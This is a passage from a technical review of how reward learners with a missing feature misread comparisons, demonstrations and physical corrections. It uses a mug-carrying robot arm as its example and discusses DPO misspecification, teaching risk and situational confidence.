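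At $p = 0.5$, where lowness and clearance are unrelated, the linear fit is exactly right, but comparisons give lowness a weight of only 0.45. The weight shrinks because the logistic curve flattens at high probabilities. Based on lowness alone, the person would pick A 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 95 per cent when A has better clearance and falls to 27 per cent when it has worse, so the average is 61 per cent. Because the learner has no clearance feature, it can't account for the times the person picks the higher route, and it fits a weaker preference for lowness.

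Medical statisticians have long known about this effect. Randomisation makes a treatment unrelated to the patients' other characteristics, so a linear estimate of the treatment's effect stays unbiased when those characteristics are left out. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) explains why a logistic estimate is still biased. The bias grows with the omitted variable's variance and weight, according to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024). In the mug example, a weight of 1 on clearance would shrink the weight on lowness to 0.80, and a weight of 4 would shrink it to 0.08.

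Shrinkage combines with the bias from related features, so the direction of the total error is hard to predict. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that, in a study of smoking and alcohol, leaving out a taste for risk can make the estimated coefficient too small even if that taste raises both. The same happens with the arm at $p = 0.6$. Lower routes tend to be clearer of the laptop, which should inflate the weight on lowness, but the learned weight is 0.75, below the true value. It exceeds the true value only when $p$ is above about 0.68.

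Finally, more answers cannot remove all of the prediction error. At $p = 0.5$ the learner correctly predicts 61 per cent of the answers, against 84 per cent for a learner with both features. Its average KL divergence levels off at 0.28, only slightly better than the 0.31 it would get by giving each answer a probability of one half. After 509 answers the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.09, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.63 and excludes the true weight.

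### When a missing feature does little harm

A missing feature does limited damage if it is unrelated to the known ones, both in the questions and wherever the agent acts afterwards. Suppose the arm has two known features with true weights of 1 and 0.5, and clearance, with a weight of 2, is still missing. If the routes in each pair differ by 1 in every feature, with independent random signs, the learned weights tend to 0.47 and 0.26. Both are about half their true size, but their ratio falls only from 2 to 1.8, so the arm trades off the two known features almost as the person would.

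Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change the choices of an agent that simply takes the highest-scoring route. Shrinkage matters more when the reward is weighed against something else, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original behaviour, because the penalty then counts for more than the developers intended.

The arm still cannot act on the preference it cannot express. With lowness alone, it always takes the lower route if the learned weight is positive and the higher route if it is negative. This is the average true reward it loses per choice on tables with different layouts:

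| | Lower route clearer in 10% of pairs | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weight (learned at $p$ = 0.5 or 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Negative weight (learned at $p$ = 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Choosing at random | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

If the features are unrelated both in training and later, the learned reward loses half as much as choosing at random. On the kind of table where the arm learned the negative weight, using that weight loses 0.3, the least possible for any rule that ignores the laptop. On a table where low routes are usually clear, however, it loses almost twice as much as choosing at random. Asking more questions of the original kind would not reveal this.

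### The same problem in language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward depends on how much training raises its probability. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can express only some reward functions, much like a learner with a feature missing. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the same kind of best fit, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

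One counterexample has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, and close to its starting point it can only give the responses rewards of $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0 respectively. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, $\alpha$ is positive because the first is better, and the second response, the best of the three, gets the lowest reward. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the second, $\alpha$ is negative and the best response gets the highest reward. When the remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs, $\alpha$ changes sign at the point where comparisons between the first and third responses make up about 65 per cent of the data.

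In the bad case, training also lowers the average true reward. This happens with unlimited answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and a starting model that gives all three responses equal probability. The result therefore depends on the proportions of the comparisons as well as on whether they cover every option.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a free variable for each response in the training data to absorb preferences the model cannot express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The model answered 39.3 per cent correctly with AuxDPO, 27.1 per cent with DPO and 25.4 per cent before this training. The gain fits their diagnosis but does not prove it, because the extra variables may help in other ways.

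Sometimes the missing feature describes the person answering instead of the options. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users rate information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

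If all pairs are equally common and the learner can give each option any score, the learned reward provably ranks the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the others. This is because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, and at the best fit each option's predicted rate must match its actual one, apart from a small correction for regularisation.

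Borda count measures how often an option wins, but not by how much. Suppose that 80 per cent of users gain 1 from the other content and 20 per cent gain 10 from hearing about the grant. On average, mentioning the grant is better by 1.2. But if each user reliably picks what is better for them, the other content wins 80 per cent of the comparisons, and its learned reward is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average. A similar reversal occurs in the mug example. At $p = 0.3$ the lower route is better by 0.2 on average, but the person picks it only 47 per cent of the time, so its learned weight is negative.

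### An error that more data does not remove

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A must beat C by six to one. Pukdee and colleagues deliberately broke this rule in an experiment with 16 items. They picked loops of three items and raised the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A above what the rewards implied. The changes cancelled out for each item, so the best-fitting reward stayed the same. They then trained a small neural network on the original preferences and on the altered ones.

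| Comparisons | Reward error, original | Reward error, altered | Probability error, original | Probability error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The learned reward approaches the same target for both the original and the altered preferences, but the predicted probabilities are less accurate for the altered ones. With 131,072 comparisons, they are off by 0.066 on average for the altered preferences and 0.028 for the original ones. The larger error was still falling slowly, from 0.072 at 32,768 comparisons, so it would probably level off somewhat below 0.066.

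The experiment demonstrates the error floor but not the shift in weights, because it kept the target reward fixed. It also contains preference cycles, which a missing laptop feature can't create between particular routes, because the person's full reward puts all routes on one scale. Hidden context can create such cycles when the comparisons come from different people, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

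The paper's error bound covers a missing feature more directly. It extends the bound for a learner that can express the true reward. If $\Delta$ stands for the reward difference between two options, the mean squared error on the test pairs is at most, up to constants,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{c^2} + \text{estimation error}\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta_{\text{best}} - \Delta_{\text{true}})^2\big].$$

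Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared gap between the person's probabilities and those of the best-fitting reward on the training pairs, and $c$ depends on how large rewards can get. Neither $\varepsilon$ nor the last term shrinks with more data. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is convex and the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward, so the $\varepsilon$ term can be dropped. The last term remains. It is about 4.3 in the mug example at $p = 0.5$ with test pairs like the training pairs, which means a typical error of 2.1 in reward differences whose true values are 3 and −1.

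### Two worlds with the same answers

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to prove that any learner must fall short when feedback is faulty. Situations arrive at random, and a fraction $\alpha$ of them are hard. There are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only in the hard situations, and acting on the wrong world's reward costs $\gamma$ on average. In hard situations, the answers favour the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other. Everywhere else they are coin tosses. After $n$ queries, the regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least

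$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

This bound falls quickly towards zero as the number of queries grows, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". If 5 per cent of situations are hard and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $0.17\gamma$ after 100 queries and $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000. Gaikwad also shows that a learner that knows which situations are hard can concentrate on them. To bring the expected loss down to $0.01\gamma$, it would go through about 4,600 situations and ask only about the roughly 230 hard ones.

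The paper's definition of the feedback does not match its proof. Suppose there are two actions and the better one switches between the worlds, as in the simulation the paper outlines. In the first world, action 1 is better and the answers favour it with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In the second, action 2 is better and the answers favour it with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, so they again favour action 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of queries can distinguish them, and knowing which situations are hard does not help. The proof instead assumes that the answers differ between the worlds, which amounts to honest but noisy feedback, so the bound describes ordinary estimation error.

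The version with identical data is closer to a missing feature, and the mug example gives two worlds that fit it. In one, the person puts a weight of 1 on lowness and 2 on clearance, and $p = 0.5$. In the other, the person puts a weight of 0.45 on lowness and 0 on clearance. Both people pick the lower route 61 per cent of the time, so a learner that cannot measure clearance gets the same data from both. If the arm is then moved to a table where every lower route passes over the laptop, the first person loses 1 whenever it takes the lower route, and the second loses 0.45 whenever it takes the higher one. Even if the arm randomises between the routes in the best possible way, one of the two people loses at least 0.31 on average, however many questions they answered beforehand.

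The rest of Gaikwad's set-up fits a missing feature less well. It assumes that the feedback is faulty, whereas here the person answers according to their real preferences and the learner cannot represent them. It also makes the bias equally strong in every hard situation, while the effect of a missing feature varies with how much the options differ on it. Finally, answers outside the hard situations are pure noise, so its learner cannot learn any useful preferences there, whereas a robot with some of the right features can.

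### Regret bounds with a term for the missing part

Some learners act while they are still learning, and theorists measure their total regret over many rounds. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, studied agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference behaviour. The penalty is $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence between the two behaviours, so a larger $\eta$ gives the agent more freedom. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error, over all situations and actions, of the best reward function the learner can express. For single-step decisions, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

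$$\eta\,\big[\,d\,\log(NT/\delta) + T\zeta^2\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $d$ measures their complexity and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. If $d$ grows slowly with $T$, the first term matters less and less per round, but the second still allows a regret of about $\eta\zeta^2$ in every round.

Abbeel and Ng's bound for demonstrations grows in proportion to the missing part of the reward, while this bound grows with its square, so halving the missing part cuts the term it adds to the bound to a quarter. The square appears because the penalised agent spreads its choices over several actions and shifts between them gradually, so a small error in the rewards has little effect close to the best mixture of actions. The advantage shrinks as $\eta$ increases, and for tasks with $H$ steps the term is also multiplied by $H^3$.

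A missing laptop feature could easily make $\zeta$ large, because one badly misjudged route is enough, even if the arm never takes it. The algorithm must also be given $\zeta$ in advance, although Hong and colleagues suggest running it with a range of guesses. It learns from noisy numerical rewards, and they leave comparisons to future work. The result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the agent must lose this much.

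In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) considered $M$ raters who each compare behaviours over $K$ rounds. Each rater's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$, up to logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A learner that treats the answers as perfect can do much worse, with regret of order $\min(\omega\sqrt{K}, K)$.

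If the deviation is the same in every round, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the average regret need not fall to zero. The deviation is in the raters' answers, so this result concerns features the raters can't see. If they judge the robot arm from a video that leaves the laptop out of the frame, adding raters who watch the same video reduces the random error but not $\omega$.

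## What demonstrations teach a learner that sees fewer features than the teacher

When a person guides the mug around the laptop by hand, the demonstration shows the detour. A learner without a laptop feature keeps only what it can measure, such as tilt and height. How much information it loses depends on how it uses the demonstration. Most of the theory concerns learners that match the demonstration's feature totals.

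### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng's matching algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary behaviour. In each round, it finds the feature weights under which the expert outscores every behaviour on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best behaviour for those weights to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. At the start of each run, the finished agent picks one behaviour from the list at random, with probabilities that bring its average feature totals as close as possible to the expert's.

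*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that several behaviours can have the same feature totals. This is harmless when the feature set is complete, but when a feature is missing, the learner can accept a worse behaviour than the one demonstrated. Suppose the person demonstrates route B from the first mug example. It goes around the laptop, with a tilt total of 1 and a height total of 2. A learner that measures only tilt and height will accept any route with those totals, including one that has the same twist of the wrist but goes straight over the laptop. That route has a laptop total of 3, so its true reward is −5, while route B's is −2.

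### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how large this loss can get. The teacher's reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1. The learner receives $A\phi(s)$ instead of $\phi(s)$, where $A$ is a matrix. In the simplest case $A$ deletes some features, but it can also rescale or blend them. If the totals of two behaviours differ by a vector $v$ with $Av = 0$, the learner cannot tell them apart. These vectors form the kernel of $A$, which contains every direction the learner cannot see. The teaching risk is the length of the projection of the true weights onto it:

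$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v = \|\mathrm{pr}(w^*)\|.$$

The teaching risk is 0 if the learner can express the true reward and 1 if it sees nothing the teacher cares about. In the mug example, the weights −1, −0.5 and −1 form a vector of length 1.5. Leaving out the laptop gives a risk of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and leaving out height gives about 0.33.

Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_L$ be the expected feature totals of the teacher and the learner. The paper's Theorem 1 states that if the learner matches what it can see to within $\varepsilon$, so that $\|A(\mu_T - \mu_L)\| < \varepsilon$, then

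$$|w^* \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_L)| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho \cdot \mathrm{diam}.$$

The diameter, $\mathrm{diam}$, is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two behaviours possible in the environment. The factor $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest amount by which $A$ scales a difference perpendicular to the kernel. The proof splits $\mu_T - \mu_L$ into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length at most $\varepsilon/\sigma(A)$ and lowers the reward by at most that much, because $w^*$ has length 1. The invisible part can be as long as the diameter and lowers the reward by at most $\rho$ per unit of length.

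More demonstrations shrink the first term by giving the learner a better estimate of the teacher's visible totals, but they do not change the second term. Suppose the weights are (0.8, 0.6), the learner cannot see the second feature, the diameter is 10, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma(A) = 1$. The bound is then $0.1 + 0.6 \times 10 = 6.1$, and 6 of that remains even if the imitation is perfect. Two behaviours in this environment can differ by at most 10 in true reward, so a bound of 6 rules out rather little.

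The factor $\sigma(A)$ matters when the learner measures a feature on a compressed scale. If a sensor reports one feature at a tenth of its size, $\sigma(A)$ is 0.1 and the same visible error of 0.1 can mean a loss of 1. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) makes a similar point about complete feature sets, where closely matched totals can still mean poor performance if the learner scales the features differently from the true reward. With a compressed feature, unlike a missing one, closer matching still reduces the loss.

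### How bad it gets in practice

The theorem describes the worst case. For the loss to reach 6, two behaviours must have the same first total and second totals that are 10 apart, and the learner must choose the wrong one. If behaviours with the same first total differ by at most 2 in the second, the loss cannot exceed 1.2. When a laptop is in the far corner of the table, it affects every route nearly equally, so the missing feature adds almost no loss.

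Haug and colleagues tested the bound on a 20 by 20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one feature per block. They gave 500 learners random matrices $A$ with between 1 and 100 rows and had each learner match an optimal teacher's totals. Performance varied less between learners as the teaching risk fell, as the theorem suggests. But many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, and Haug and colleagues call the bound overly conservative. High-risk learners did better when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because they then only needed to know where some good block was, even a distant one.

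### When a weaker demonstration is the safer lesson

One example in the paper has five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (before scaling). The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has a weight of zero, so the teaching risk is 1.

The optimal policy heads right and then shuttles between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step in the long run. Its mirror image heads left and earns −0.75, but visits the middle cell equally often. A learner that matches totals with a deterministic policy could choose either. Suppose the teacher instead shuttles between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns 0.25. The only other match is the mirror image, which earns −0.25. The worst outcome is therefore better after the weaker demonstration.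 A learner that picked either match with equal probability would earn zero on average after either demonstration.

A demonstration with a lower reward can help by more than this. With the weights (0.8, 0.6) again and the second feature unseen, suppose the achievable totals fill a disc of radius 5 around zero. The best behaviour has totals (4, 3) and a reward of 5. A learner that matches only the 4 may end up at (4, −3), with a reward of 1.4. If the teacher instead demonstrates (5, 0), which has a reward of 4, the learner is certain to earn 4 too, because no other point in the disc has a first total of 5. The worst loss after an optimal demonstration is 3.6 in this example, well below the theorem's bound of 6.

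### Why the best behaviour looks like a mistake

In the disc example, the learner can express only rewards that are multiples of the first feature. If more of that feature is good, the best behaviour is (5, 0), and the teacher who demonstrates (4, 3) appears to fall short by 1 on that feature. If more of it is bad, the teacher looks far worse. Proposition 1 in the paper shows more generally that whenever the teaching risk is positive, truly optimal behaviour is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the reward that is zero everywhere.

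The proposition assumes that the achievable totals form a solid region with a smooth boundary, where each boundary point is best for only one direction of reward. At the teacher's optimum that direction is $w^*$, which the learner cannot express. In environments with finitely many states and actions, however, the achievable totals form a polytope, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes, and a corner of a polytope can be best for many rewards. For example, if the only options are mixtures of three routes with totals (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third route is best under the true weights and also under the first feature alone. The demonstration then looks perfect to the learner, although the teaching risk is still 0.6. Haug and colleagues define their model with finitely many states and actions, so the proposition is best read as describing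 what tends to happen when there are very many possible behaviours.

A second theorem limits how suboptimal the teacher can appear to the learner. Under at least one reward the learner can express, with weights of length 1, the teacher's optimal behaviour falls short of the maximum by at most $\mathrm{diam} \cdot \|A\| \cdot \rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector. For the disc, this bound is 7.5 and the actual shortfall is 1.

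### Choosing which features to teach

Demonstrations cannot reduce the teaching risk, so Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features. The teacher might do this by installing an extra sensor on a car, guiding a robot arm through a few movements that show the feature, or telling a human learner about something they had overlooked. Each new feature adds a row to $A$. If the teacher could teach any combination of features, teaching $w^*$ itself would reduce the teaching risk to zero in one step, so the paper restricts the teacher to a fixed list of features.

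The TRGREEDY algorithm picks the feature from the list that lowers the teaching risk most, lets the learner match the demonstrations again, and repeats. For a robot arm that carries a mug and measures only its tilt, the risk is 0.75. Adding height would lower the risk to 0.67, and adding the laptop feature would lower it to 0.33, so the teacher starts with the laptop feature.

In 100 runs on a small grid with a few valuable blocks and a few obstacles, the algorithm usually began with one of these. Haug and colleagues then compared TRGREEDY with two other ways of choosing features on 100 random grids, each with 70 teachable features. It clearly beat random choice but did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature and kept the one that gave the best performance. That method took far longer, though, and the teacher had to know the learner's algorithm,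 while TRGREEDY needs only the true weights and the kernel of $A$.

Ignoring the diameter is a drawback of TRGREEDY, because the teaching risk depends on the units of the features. If the arm's designer measures closeness to the laptop from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the person's weight on it becomes −0.1 and the risk of leaving it out drops from 0.67 to 0.09, although the person cares about the laptop as much as before. In the theorem, the diameter grows to make up for this, but TRGREEDY doesn't use the diameter and would now teach height first. This problem did not arise in the grid experiments because all the blocks used the same scale.

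### Fitting the lesson to the learner

A teacher who cannot change the learner's features can still change the demonstrations. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) studied learners that know all the reward features but have their own preferences. The learners moved around a 10 by 10 grid collecting objects worth 1, 0.9 or 0.2, and some preferred to avoid cells of certain colours. A teacher who ignored these preferences demonstrated the optimal policy, which was to go to a top-value object and stay there. A learner-aware teacher chose the demonstrations that would lead each learner to the highest reward. The table gives the average reward over ten random grids.

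| Number of features the learner avoids | Teacher ignores the learner's preferences | Teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Optimal demonstrations taught the restricted learners almost nothing, because the demonstrations led to objects these learners would not approach and did not show that the second-best objects were also valuable. In another experiment, teachers did not know the learner's constraints, but saw its feature totals after each lesson and adjusted the next one. These teachers quickly came close to the results of a teacher with full knowledge.

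*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) applies the same idea to a gap in what the learner can observe. The teacher and student are both neural networks, and the student copies actions instead of inferring a reward. In one task the agent has to reach a particular corner of a grid, and only the teacher can observe which one. An ordinary teacher goes straight there, and students that copied it succeeded 24 per cent of the time. RAIL trains the teacher on an encoding that keeps only the information both can observe, and both then succeeded every time. When the teacher's reward signal was allowed to alter the encoding, the encoding included private information again and the student's success rate fell to 28 per cent.

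Students trained by trial and error, with no teacher, also solved this task, so their own observations were sufficient and the failure came from the ordinary demonstrations. An agent that doesn't know the right corner can visit all four. The arm with no laptop feature can't make up for the missing information by exploring, because no movement reveals where the laptop is. A teacher restricted to the arm's features would ignore the laptop too.

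### What the teacher has to know

To calculate the teaching risk, the teacher needs the exact weights of the true reward. People who could write these down would have little need to give demonstrations. The formula is therefore more useful for reasoning about which omissions would be serious than for calculating a real person's teaching risk.

The teacher also has to know which features the learner lacks, and people often don't. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), 87 people online taught a virtual agent to sort objects into bins. Objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape, but in one condition the agent had no shape feature. Without feedback, people overestimated how well it had learned this rule. When the agent showed its guess before each placement, their estimates became more accurate, but only after they had given it more examples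 of the rule it could not learn. The agent's final performance was worse with feedback, possibly because it could fit the extra examples only with features unrelated to shape.

A teacher could instead work out what the learner has understood by watching it act. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes an earlier method by Kamalaruban and colleagues in which the teacher knows nothing about the learner's features but can request many trajectories from every starting state, which is demanding for a real robot. Zayanov and colleagues use only one trajectory per round, but they assume that the teacher and learner share the same features.

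The theory of teaching risk also assumes that the learner's features are a linear function of the teacher's. A sensor that only reports whether the mug is within 10 centimetres of the laptop violates this assumption, because its output jumps from 0 to 1 while closeness changes smoothly. In more general settings, the loss can still be split into a term that more data can shrink and one that it cannot. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a bound for learners that copy actions over $T$ steps. If the learner and expert differ only in the expert's private information, the loss is at most of order $T^2(\varepsilon + \delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning error and $\delta$ reflects what the expert observes and the learner cannot recover from past observations. If the learner can recover all of it, $\delta$ is zero.

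Finally, as with a complete feature set, the guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that most research on teaching such learners has this limitation. A missing feature makes it worse. Moving the laptop from the far corner to the middle of the table doesn't change the teaching risk, but routes with the same tilt and height can now differ widely in how close they come to the laptop, so an omission that barely mattered before can spoil the task.

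## What happens when a correction concerns something the robot does not represent

A robot that learns from corrections changes its plan while moving, so misreading a push affects its behaviour immediately. Whether it misreads the push depends on how it converts the force on its arm into a change in the reward weights.

### From a push to new weights

In the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, the robot first measures the push as a set of torques at its joints. It then estimates the route the person wanted by bending the planned one:

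$$\xi_{\text{corrected}} = \xi_{\text{planned}} + \mu A^{-1} U.$$

$U$ holds the push at the present moment and zeros at all other times, and $\mu$ sets how far the route bends. The matrix $A$ spreads the bend over the neighbouring points and keeps the start and goal fixed. Suppose the route has eleven points between start and goal, and a push in the middle raises the mug by a third of the arm's reach. With the $A$ used in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the lift tapers off evenly on both sides, and the sum of the heights of the points rises by twice the arm's reach.

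The robot then updates its weights with step size $\alpha$, plans the best route under the new weights and follows it. Its controller behaves like a spring, so the person can still push the arm off course.

The update follows from the Boltzmann model. After an approximation, the log-probability of a correction is $w \cdot \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in feature totals, plus terms that do not involve the weights. The robot also assumes that the true weights lie near its current ones, with variance $\alpha$. It therefore maximises

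$$w \cdot \Delta\Phi - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|w - w_{\text{old}}\|^2,$$

and the maximum is at $w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$. The derivation assumes that the bent route is better than the planned one according to a reward the robot can express.

Learning from a person's pushes works well when the robot represents the feature being corrected. Bajcsy and colleagues compared a robot that learned this way with one that yielded to each push and then returned to its original route. Their ten participants pushed the learning robot for less time and with less force, and rated its understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. But in every task the learning robot had only two features, its velocity and the feature the person had to correct, so the study did not test what happens when that feature is missing.

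### A push away from the laptop

Now take a robot that measures height and tilt but has no laptop feature. Its weight on height is 0. As the mug approaches the laptop, the person pushes the arm sideways, and the push happens to raise the arm as well. The total height rises by 2. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on height becomes

$$0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1,$$

so the robot now prefers to carry the mug high, which nobody asked for. (Papers that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward reverse the sign, so there the weight goes from 0 to −1.) If the robot had started with the person's true weight of −0.5, the same push would have changed it to +0.5 and reversed a preference that was already correct.

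*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. A person pushes the robot's arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance to people. It registers only that the arm has moved closer to the table, so it learns to keep the arm low.

The person can push the mug back down, but this only restores the earlier weight on height, and the mug may still pass over the laptop. In a later example from Bobu and colleagues, the robot represented only distance to the table, while the person kept trying to straighten the cup. The pushes changed the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

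### Learning about one feature at a time

Pushes can also have side effects on features the robot does represent. Someone who presses a seven-jointed arm down towards the table may tilt the cup by accident, and the robot then learns about tilt as well as height. As a remedy, Bajcsy and three co-authors proposed in 2018 that the robot update only one weight per correction. According to *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, people taught the robot better this way, especially when several features needed changing.

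According to Losey and colleagues, the robot would ideally calculate, for each feature, how its best route would change if only that feature's weight changed, and then pick the feature whose predicted change best matches the push. This is too slow to do during a trip, so the robot picks the feature whose total changed most, with all features on a common scale. The person can still correct a different feature at the next moment.

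When the simulated person corrected the arm perfectly, updating every weight gave the same result as updating one. Losey and colleagues then simulated someone who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When height and cup angle both needed correcting, the one-feature rule brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only height was wrong, it kept the cup-angle preference more accurate but learned the height preference less accurately. This may be because the rule does not update the height weight when a push tilts the cup more than it lowers the arm. In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer weight changes in the wrong direction, but participants did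 not push significantly less.

The rule of updating only one weight does not solve the laptop problem. Suppose the sideways push raises total height by 2 and total tilt by 0.5. Updating every weight adds 1 to the weight on height and 0.25 to the weight on tilt. Updating only one leaves the weight on tilt unchanged but still adds 1 to the weight on height, because the rule always updates the weight on one of the features the robot has.

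### Why uncertainty about the weights is not enough

Keeping a probability for every possible set of weights, instead of a single estimate, doesn't help either. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so if every set explains the push badly, the least bad one still gains probability.

In a small example of this, the person can do nothing, push straight up, push straight down, or push sideways and up. Pushing straight up or down changes total height by 2 and takes 1 unit of effort. Pushing sideways and up also raises it by 2 but takes 4 units. The robot starts with three possible weights on height, all equally likely, and scores each option as the weight times the change in height, minus the effort. The person, thinking of the laptop, pushes sideways and up.

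| Weight on height | Probability of this push at $\beta = 1$ | Belief if $\beta$ is fixed at 1 | Probability of this push at $\beta = 0.1$ | Belief if $\beta$ may be 1 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07% | 1% | 16% | 26% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 23% | 19% | 33% |
| +1 | 3.5% | 76% | 22% | 41% |

With $\beta$ fixed at 1, no candidate gives this push a probability above 4 per cent. Someone who wanted the mug higher would have pushed straight up. Even so, the robot assigns a 76 per cent probability to the person wanting the mug high, and a second identical push would raise that to 92 per cent.

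In the last two columns, the robot uses the remedy of Bobu and colleagues and infers $\beta$, the person's apparent consistency, together with the weights. If no weights explain the push well, a low $\beta$ fits it best. Here the probability that $\beta$ is 0.1 rises from 50 to 93 per cent. At a low $\beta$ all the candidates make similar predictions, so the push gives little information about the weights, and the probability that the person wants the mug high rises only from 33 to 41 per cent.

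Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's situational confidence. They give every weight vector the same length so that values of $\beta$ are comparable. They suggest that when $\beta$ is low for every candidate, a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification, while in other settings it could ignore the input and carry on.

### Comparing the push with an easier one

Considering every combination of weights and $\beta$ takes too long while the arm is moving, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ first, from effort alone. They assume that the person decides how the known features should change and then looks for the easiest push that produces that change. All pushes that produce the same change get the same task reward, whatever the weights are, so the robot can estimate $\beta$ without knowing them.

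Let $u$ be the actual push and $u^*$ the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the known features. After another approximation, the probability of $u$ is proportional to $\beta^{k/2}\,e^{-\beta\lambda(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. The value of $\beta$ that maximises this is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}.$$

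The denominator measures wasted effort. Suppose height is the known feature, the upward part of a push has size 1, $k = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$. A push 20 degrees from vertical gives a $\hat\beta$ of about 26. A push 60 degrees from vertical, like the sideways one in the table, has size 2 and gives $7/(2 \times 3)$, or about 1.2, because the person spent most of their effort on something other than height.

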